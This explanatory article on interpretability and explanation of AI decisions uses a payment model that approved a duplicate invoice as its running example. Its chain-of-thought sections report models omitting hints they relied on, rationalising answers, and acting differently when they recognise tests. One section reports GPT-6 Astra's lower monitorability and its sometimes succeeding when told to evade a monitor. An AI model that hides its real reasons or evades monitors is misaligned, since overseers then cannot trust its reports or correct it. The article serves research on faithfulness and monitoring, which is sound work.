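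Gao and colleagues examined three circuits closely, and each took about one researcher-day, even though they had picked tasks that looked simple. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers think they are unlikely ever to match leading models. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can each be explained individually, unlike the weights of a dense model. This extends the approach to smaller parts of the network but doesn't remove the labor or the extra computation.

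The payment company needs to explain the dense model it already has. To help explain existing models like this, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed a sparse model's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. Still, training a sparse model for one narrow task, such as spotting duplicates, seems more realistic than training one to imitate everything the payment model does.

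### Reading activations in words

Labelling thousands of features takes a lot of work, so some researchers translate activations directly into words. The tool that Gurnee and colleagues used for the Spanish passages is called the Jacobian lens. It relies on the matrix

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

which describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ affects the final layer at that token or a later one, $t'$, averaged over tokens and 1,000 prompts. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and apply the model's usual last step for turning activations into token scores. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from what the activation does in one particular text.

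On a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list included "spider", though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the activity for "spider" with activity for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, replacements like this produced the answer that matched the replacement 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

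The same study also shows that a strong signal isn't always an important one. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the hidden steps and split each probe's direction into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, yet swapping it produced the new answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from affecting the first part, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

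Reading with the lens takes little computation once the matrices exist, so the payment company could look for words such as "duplicate" or "urgent" throughout the third call. But the lens only covers concepts that fit into a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. For example, a list containing "duplicate" and "approve" wouldn't show whether the network had detected the problem or ruled it out. The lens may also miss routine computations. When the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, no line-length numbers appeared on the list, but they did appear when the researchers asked for the length.

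Other tools describe an activation in whole sentences. Gurnee and colleagues mention models trained to answer questions about activations, and natural-language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description and then try to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. These descriptions can express relationships that a list of words can't, such as "the invoice number matches, but the payment is urgent", but they take much more computation to produce and may include claims with no basis in the activation. Even a fluent description therefore needs the same test as a probe, which is to change the activity it describes and see whether the model's answer changes.

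Anthropic has begun to include internal analysis in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes training episodes in which the model worked out one answer to a problem but kept writing another. In such episodes, researchers found active features that they associated with panic and anxiety. The activity of these features helps describe what happened, but it doesn't show that they caused the wrong answer. For the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers also suppressed activity related to recognising a test, and the model behaved worse in some tests. This is better evidence of a cause, because the behaviour changed when researchers changed the activity.

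Gurnee and colleagues report a similar result with the lens. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings, and removing the corresponding activity could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. But they do not consider monitoring with the lens sufficient, partly because a harmful behaviour could become routine enough to bypass the activity that the lens reads. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that if their graphs revealed no problem, that would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

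### How much of a network to explain

Some researchers hope to reverse engineer whole networks, so that people could follow any decision from input to output. The best argument for this is that narrower methods usually need a hypothesis to test, and it may not occur to anyone at the payment company to test the invoice's layout. Lindsey and colleagues argue that thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest step, and that tools that make few assumptions can reveal mechanisms nobody would have guessed.

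Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argue for more modest aims in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They recommend choosing a concrete problem, trying simple methods before complicated ones, and measuring progress by performance on a task. Earlier that year, the team had reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after finding that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, especially when the requests differed from the training examples.

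A test like this also makes researchers less likely to mistake a convincing story for progress. But a method can succeed at the task without explaining the model's decisions. For example, a probe that flags likely duplicate payments could save the company a lot of money even if it doesn't show why the model approves them.

The two sides disagree less than they may seem to. Lindsey and colleagues call simpler methods complementary to theirs. Gao and colleagues suggest studying narrow tasks because explaining a leading model in full would take too many resources. They also acknowledge that capable models may do complicated things in ways that have no simple description. If so, better tools would still leave some decisions without an explanation short enough for a person to use.

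For one wrong payment, patching is a better place to start than a full attribution graph. The company already suspects that the model either missed the match between the invoices or let other evidence outweigh it, and it can test both possibilities by patching a few dozen places in the network. A full graph makes more sense if those tests fail and nobody has another idea. In either case, the company should try the repair on other duplicates before relying on it, because a change that corrects this error may not correct the next one.

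## The model's own account of its reasoning

A company that can't patch a model's activations can still read what the model writes about its decision. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, and any of them will produce an explanation afterwards if asked why it approved the invoice. People can also ask the model about its current internal state, such as whether the idea of urgency is active.

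The model writes its chain of thought before the word "approve", so the chain of thought can help produce that word. An explanation requested afterward can't have influenced the decision and can only describe it. A report on an internal state is evidence about that state only if the state caused the report. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and asking again.

### How written reasoning takes part in the computation

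Suppose the payment model writes "The supplier is trusted and the payment is urgent" before it writes "approve". That sentence is part of the network's input, along with the context, when it computes the probabilities for the decisive word. If the model had written "The invoice number matches an earlier payment" instead, "approve" would probably have been less likely.

Earlier forward passes leave behind activations as well as text. At each new token, an attention head can use the activations at earlier tokens, but only those from layers below its own. What the last layer computes can reach the first layer only through the token that the software samples. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the activations at a single position contain thousands of numbers. The written reasoning can therefore affect the answer and still omit most of what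 affected it. For example, the network might encode the invoice's layout early on, write nothing about it, and use that information when it outputs "approve".

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning and not on another factor that the reasoning hides. The text must include every critical cause, though not every internal calculation. Finally, the reasoning must be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law. The last condition is an awkward test of faithfulness, as they partly concede, because an accurate account of a model's bad reasoning would fail it.

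### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The first well-known tests date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and supported whichever option they had picked.

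Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased it or replaced it with dots, and checked whether the answer changed. A model that gives the same answer without the reasoning didn't need it. The results varied widely between tasks, so the same model may rely on its text for one kind of question and ignore it for another. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds a related test that inserts errors and measures whether they affect what the model writes next.

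In 2025, Chen and colleagues inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and counted how often models' written reasoning mentioned a hint they had used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their reasoning mentioned exploiting them less than 2% of the time.

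Barez and colleagues also describe a case in which a prompt posed a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that led to 4, one of which gave a cosine as 0.8. The steps did not reveal that the model had worked backwards, but an attribution graph showed that it had chosen 0.8 because that value would produce 4.

These tests all use artificial prompts, but Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found similar problems with ordinary ones. Some models made a mistake partway through a calculation and later used the correct value without comment. For instance, a model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then add 13, the right length, to the other two sides. On difficult competition problems, models sometimes made illogical leaps and still reached the correct solution. A careful reader could catch such errors without access to the network,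 because the steps don't lead to the answer, but couldn't tell that the model had left out a hint if the rest of its reasoning was coherent.

### Repeating the test on newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, some released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint. For a given question, every hint pointed to the same wrong option, and a hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of weights a model used for each token hardly predicted it.

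DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. The definition matters, and Young also tried a second method on the same text. It first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Three other models judged the remaining cases.

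| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

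A model that mentions the professor and then claims to have solved the problem independently would pass the phrase search but could fail the stricter judgement. Nearly all the switches after a professor's hint therefore count as honest under the phrase search, but little more than half do under the stricter judgement.

The figure for the first hint may also be too low. Young tested a sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and it produced only 186 switches. Some of those may have been accidents, since a model can change its answer for no particular reason. If accidental switches were equally common with the first hint, they could make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases. The hint would have had no effect in those cases, so reasoning that didn't mention it would be accurate.

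Whether a model acknowledges a hint can depend more on the kind of hint than on the model. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints to logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is a problem for the payment company because "the supplier is trusted" reads like ordinary helpful information, which a model may not acknowledge using.

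### Whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an incomplete account can still be faithful. They ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it in every setting. In one further test of the failures, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, which changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. This shows that the text affected the answer, but not that it described the reasons correctly, because a convincing rationalisation could pass the same test.

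They also sampled many answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ chains of thought would mention the hint. For one model and a professor's hint, this chance rose to about 0.9 with 16 attempts. They take the increase as a sign that the model leaves the hint out to save space. For the other two models the chance stayed below 0.5, and for less conspicuous hints extra attempts made little difference.

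The high figure is less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt mentions the hint with probability $q$, the chance of at least one mention is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

With $q=0.13$ and $k=16$, this is 0.89, so a model could get a high score even if it omitted the hint 87% of the time. The company has one chain of thought from the call that approved the duplicate, and it needs to know whether that one is complete.

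Zaman and Srivastava's most useful experiment separates a hint's effect through the written reasoning from its effect by other routes. The company could test the remark about urgency in the same way. It would save the reasoning from one run with the remark and one without it, then pair each saved reasoning with each of the two prompts and measure the probability of "approve". The probabilities here are invented.

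| Context | Reasoning text taken from | Probability of "approve" |
|---|---|---|
| With the remark | The run with the remark | 0.73 |
| Without the remark | The run with the remark | 0.60 |
| With the remark | The run without the remark | 0.25 |
| Without the remark | The run without the remark | 0.10 |

Changing only the text raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.60, while changing only the context raises it to 0.25. Most of the remark's effect therefore comes through the text, even if the text never mentions urgency. For example, the remark might have led the model to write "the details appear to be in order" instead of comparing the invoice numbers. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints can act partly through the text.

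This is a good argument against dismissing written reasoning as decoration, but someone who read only "the details appear to be in order" would never suspect the remark about urgency. Barez and colleagues now accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They recommend using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but checking them before treating them as explanations. They are right that many researchers skip the check. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers, and in 21.7% the central claims depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

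### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Korbak and colleagues (2025) give a different reason to value the text. A network can do only a limited number of sequential steps in one forward pass, so for a long enough problem it has to write down intermediate results. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish text that rationalises an answer from text that carries out part of the computation. If a model can't multiply two long numbers in one pass, the partial products in its text are part of the calculation, and anyone can check them.

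Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a system can carry out without an interpretable intermediate step. For a function $f$, they define depth as

$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\text{length}(P)$$

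Here $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes $f$ from simple operations, and $P$ is a path through it from input to output. The definition uses the shallowest circuit so that wasteful programming doesn't make a network look deeper than it is. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums can be added together.

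Their worked example has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps (a multiplication and a ReLU), the second takes 4 (a multiplication, two rounds of addition and a ReLU), and the output takes 3 (a multiplication and two rounds of addition), for a total of 9. The same method gives 4,490 steps for the smallest version of Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper limits, since nobody can check every possible circuit for a shallower one.

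The result also depends on what counts as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that developers can apply before training. Written tokens count if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, if developers haven't added new kinds of output, and if they haven't altered the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data. For a standard language model with $L$ layers, $d$ activations per token in each layer and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is then roughly

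$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

With 32 layers, 4,096 activations and 131,072 tokens, the depth is $32\times(48+17+17)=2{,}624$. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32 steps. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning whose depth exceeded 17,000. But if the example model fed its activations back into itself 100 times without drawing a token, its depth would be about 262,400.

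The measure describes how much reasoning a network could do without writing it out, not what it actually does. It also doesn't account for whether people can understand the chain of thought, so the depth would stay the same if training made the text unintelligible. Sheffield and colleagues designed it this way so that it could be calculated before training, and they recommend testing legibility separately.

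The argument from necessity covers little, as the approval of the duplicate invoice shows. A circuit can compare two ten-digit invoice numbers by checking all ten pairs of digits in parallel, then combine the results in four more steps. A network with thousands of steps available doesn't need to write down any of this work. The argument is much stronger for a long investigation, where an agent has to keep track of what it has found, than for a call that compares two numbers and answers yes or no.

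### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Monitorability is how well a reader, usually another model, can infer something about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because an incomplete chain of thought may still contain the fact the monitor needs.

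In some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers changed the prompt and asked the monitor whether the change had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps Astra had taken or predict a property of its output, such as whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score, g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

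When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths, though the difference shrank as the reasoning grew longer. OpenAI found that most of the gap came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which often omitted the evidence the monitor needed and was sometimes empty. In two tests, Astra still scored lower when the reasoning was equally long. In one of them, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument. However, Astra's final answers in that test cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did.

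OpenAI also tested Astra by telling it to evade the monitor, and Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The decline therefore doesn't show that Astra misbehaves more, but it does mean that a reader can learn less from a short chain of thought. Astra would probably write a short one for a routine invoice.

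Some outsiders suspected that the network's design was responsible. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* that part of Astra passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Such loops can increase opaque serial depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the company had limited their use to keep the reasoning legible. He also said the depth of its current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear but think greater depth could have contributed significantly. OpenAI's explanation, that the text is shorter, doesn't rule this out, because a network that can do more in each pass needs less text.

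### Explanations and reports requested afterwards

If the company asks the model why it approved the invoice, the model generates its reply in new forward passes. When the original context and answer are still in the conversation, these passes can use much the same activations as before, so the model could in principle report what happened. It could also ignore them and give the explanation a person typically would. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done this when it claimed to have carried the 1 in 36 + 59.

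In 2025, Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether a model can report its internal state at all. He recorded the pattern of activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the most effective layer and strength. In some runs, the model reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred this from its own text.

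In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the word's pattern to the earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. This is evidence that such answers depend partly on internal activity. It also shows that the model can invent a reason for something the experimenter did. A model that succeeds 20% of the time with a single strong, artificial concept is far from being able to explain reliably why trust outweighed a matching invoice number.

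Models can also learn to explain themselves. In 2025, Belinda Li and colleagues trained language models to describe what their internal features represent, how changes to their activations would affect the output, and which parts of the input mattered. The training answers came from interpretability experiments like those in earlier sections. Models explained themselves better than other models explained them, which suggests that they have some useful access to their own workings. But if an experiment gives a misleading answer, a model trained on it will learn to repeat that answer. Leave-one-out, for example, is misleading when either of two reasons is enough on its own.

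*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) concerns reasoning written before the answer. Counterfactual simulation tests whether a reader of the reasoning can predict the model's answer to an altered question. In the invoice example, if the reasoning stressed urgency, a reader should be able to predict the model's answer when the remark about urgency is removed. The work also used several instructions to elicit the reasoning. The default required the reasoning to support the final answer, which a rationalisation would also do. Another quoted Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness and required the model to include everything causally important.

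### Reasoning text that users cannot read

The company may not have the chain of thought. OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and showed users a generated summary. During 2025 Anthropic and Google also began to replace raw reasoning with summaries in their main models. Providers have a commercial motive to withhold raw reasoning, because competitors can use it to train cheaper models. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 can save the full text.

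Summarizing the reasoning is another step where information can be lost. If the raw text reads "the numbers match, but this is urgent" and the summary is "checked the invoice details", the trace will mislead the company even though the original reasoning was informative. The provider can still read the original, and OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra includes the full chain of thought.

Young's results show some of what users miss if they see only the final answer. A simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress acknowledgement of the hint. Part of the gap may have a simpler explanation, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one option and many answers may have been too short to mention anything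 else.

### Reconstructing reasoning with Watson

When a model returns an answer without readable reasoning, someone can try to reconstruct that reasoning. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this by giving the original input to a copy of the model with the same settings. If the model can fill in missing text between a given beginning and end, the tool has the copy write reasoning that would connect the input to the answer. Otherwise, it prompts the copy to reason step by step and discards any attempt that reaches a different answer.

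Watson then hides each part of the input in turn and measures how far the probabilities of the original output shift. A language model checks each reconstruction against the ten most and ten least influential parts. It rejects any reconstruction that gives too little weight to the most influential parts or too much to the least influential. Once at least ten reconstructions have passed, another model summarises what they have in common.

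Rombaut and colleagues tried this on two cases where a coding agent looked for a bug in the wrong file. In one, the reconstruction focused on a test file. After a developer added a hint that the fix wasn't in any test file, the agent found the right place. The reconstruction was useful, but the hint could have helped whatever the agent's reason for choosing the test file.

In larger experiments, a model wrote hints for the agent, using either the agent's answer alone or the answer and Watson's reconstruction. One coding agent found the right location in 71 of 103 tasks with the answer-only hints and 75 with Watson's. Another found it in 33 of 57 tasks with the answer-only hints and 34 with Watson's. Neither these differences nor those on multiple-choice questions were statistically significant.

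The researchers also compared Watson's reconstructions with reasoning that the open model Qwen3-8B wrote itself. They ran the model on 374 questions, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off, and applied Watson to the answers from the second run. The two runs gave the same answer on 307 questions, and a language model judged the two accounts equivalent for 212 of those (69%). This figure measures only the agreement between two texts. The run that Watson explained had no written reasoning, so the network may have reached the same answer in a different way than it did with reasoning on.

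Rombaut and colleagues suggest that where Watson's text differs from the model's own reasoning, Watson's may be closer to the truth, because a model's own reasoning is often unfaithful. If so, agreement between the two isn't evidence that Watson is right either. Watson fills in the text between a question and a known answer, which is also how one would produce a rationalisation. So only the check against influential parts of the input ties Watson's account to the original call.

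That check has the same weakness as leave-one-out. If trust and urgency were each enough for approval on its own, both would rank among the least influential parts, and Watson could reject an account that correctly named them. An account could also pass the check while describing a comparison of invoice numbers that never took place. The company could test Watson on both the copies of its model trained to rely on a harmless remark and the copies that ignore it. If Watson mentioned the remark equally often for both, its accounts would be plausible but not faithful. Until Watson passes such a test, the company should use its accounts only as suggestions for which sentences to remove or which activations to patch.

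## Whether explanations help the people who need them

Even if the payment company finds an explanation of the third call that passes every test described so far, an accountant who reads it may be no better at deciding which payments to release. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations help, and few papers on explanation methods include any.

Researchers can ask participants how much they trust a model, test whether they can predict its answers, or count how many decisions they get right. An explanation can improve one of these measures and worsen another. An accountant might trust the payment model more without being able to predict its answers, or learn to predict them well and still release the duplicate payment.

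### Predicting a model's answers

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran randomised experiments with 3,800 participants in total. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards. The models were functionally identical and differed only in how many input features they had and whether participants could see how they worked.

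Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at working out what it would predict, an ability close to what Lipton calls simulatability. But they were no more likely to follow the model's predictions when doing so would have helped them. When a model made a sizable mistake, people who could see how it worked were worse at noticing and correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information overloaded them. An accountant shown every factor and its weight might likewise check the arithmetic and miss a duplicate invoice number.

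Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether algorithmic explanations of a model's answers help people predict its behaviour on new text or tabular inputs. They compared five methods: LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the answer; Decision Boundary, which shows how the input would have to change to get a different answer; Prototype, which points to similar cases; and a combination of these four. New inputs matter because an explanation often gives away the answer it comes with. For example, anyone who reads "the supplier is trusted and the matter is urgent" can guess "approve" without understanding the model.

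Hase and Bansal found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. LIME helped with tabular data, and Prototype helped people predict how the model's answer would change when the input changed. The other methods may have had benefits too small for the experiment to detect. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, so the payment company shouldn't choose a method by asking its accountants which one they like.

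Other experiments have gone better. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites work by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would respond to changes in the input.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

If a person and a model make different mistakes, they could do better together than either would alone. Earlier studies reported that explanations made such teams more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in those studies the model alone was more accurate than the person or the team, so people could improve just by agreeing with the model more often, whatever the explanation said.

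Bansal and colleagues used three datasets and a model about as accurate as their participants. People working with the model did better than either the person or the model alone, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

A simple formula shows why accuracy alone can hide this problem. Suppose an accountant makes a yes-or-no decision after seeing the model's recommendation. If the model is right with probability $q$, and the accountant accepts right advice with probability $r$ and wrong advice with probability $w$, the accuracy of the team is

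$$A=q\,r+(1-q)(1-w)$$

Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 invoices. Without explanations, the accountant accepts 85% of the right recommendations and 35% of the wrong ones. That makes 81 correct decisions: 68 right recommendations accepted and 13 wrong ones rejected. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, the accountant makes 76 + 11 = 87 correct decisions, but accepts nine wrong recommendations instead of seven. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs more than four times as much as rejecting a right one, the explanations lose the company money. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, explanations didn't raise accuracy, presumably because the gains on good advice and the losses on bad advice roughly cancelled out.

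Explanations from language models have a similar effect. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the reply included sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. For the accountant, a link to the record of the earlier payment might therefore be more useful than a fluent paragraph about the supplier.

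An explanation can win trust without containing any information. Hatherley and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations led people to report about as much trust as real ones. An empty explanation of the payment would be "the system approved this invoice because it met the conditions for approval". They also cite Vered and colleagues, who studied automation bias, the habit of relying on an automatic cue instead of looking for information. In their study, explanations didn't reduce this bias and sometimes increased it.

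### Clinicians and a biased model

One hope is that explanations will help users notice when a model is relying on the wrong thing. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with hospital-based physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 of them saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

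When the clinicians saw the standard model's predictions and explanations, they were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than without the model. That gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so the explanations account for at most part of it. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the drop.

The explanations revealed the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area was irrelevant to the diagnosis, conclude that the model was unreliable for this patient, and disregard its answer. The study used written cases in a survey, so clinicians might behave differently with a patient in front of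 them. Still, it suggests that a faithful explanation may not be enough to help clinicians.

Hatherley and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024). Radiologists looking for lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the model also highlighted part of the image than when they used the black-box model alone. They were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, the pattern Bansal and colleagues had hoped to find.

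One possible reason for the difference is that a radiologist can look at a highlighted spot on a lung and judge whether it is a lesion. Highlighted bones give a clinician a reason to distrust the model but don't help with the diagnosis. If this is right, the payment company should show its accountants the new invoice next to the earlier payment with the same number. A list of scores for "trusted" and "urgent" might describe the network better, but it wouldn't help them see that the invoice was a duplicate.

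The timing of the advice may also matter. Buçinca and colleagues have studied ways of interrupting quick judgements, and Hatherley and colleagues suggest making users wait 30 seconds or commit to their own answer before they see the model's. An accountant who has already marked an invoice as a duplicate would at least notice the disagreement when the model approves it. These steps would waste time on routine invoices, so the company might reserve them for large payments.

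### An explanation owed to the person affected

Someone denied credit because of a model's output isn't using the model and can't overrule it. She needs to know whether the denial was based on a mistake and how to challenge it. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles such a person to know.

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. It declined to say more, claiming a trade secret.

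An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least to justify withholding it. Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce that ruling, decided the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing further. CK went back to court. The second court appointed an expert, who said CK should receive the data about her used in the score, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

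In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The right applies when a decision based solely on automated processing has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Its main purpose is to let that person express a view on the decision and contest it.

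The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. According to the judgment, the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. If the profiling behind the refusal differed from the score that CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference.

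A company that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect other people's data, must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court. That body, rather than the company, weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, which the Court found incompatible with the GDPR. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to decide CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet. She may still not be allowed to see the formula.

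### When Article 86 applies

The GDPR right doesn't cover the many decisions that aren't fully automated. For example, a bank employee may read a model's credit score and then make the decision. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers this situation. It entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, which they must request from the deployer, the organisation using the system.

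Article 86 covers decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those used in credit, employment and education, but not those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively, as the Court requires under the GDPR.

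Neither right helps with the duplicate invoice. The supplier received too much money, and paying invoices isn't one of the listed uses. That would change if the company used the same model to decide whether to offer credit to a self-employed plumber.

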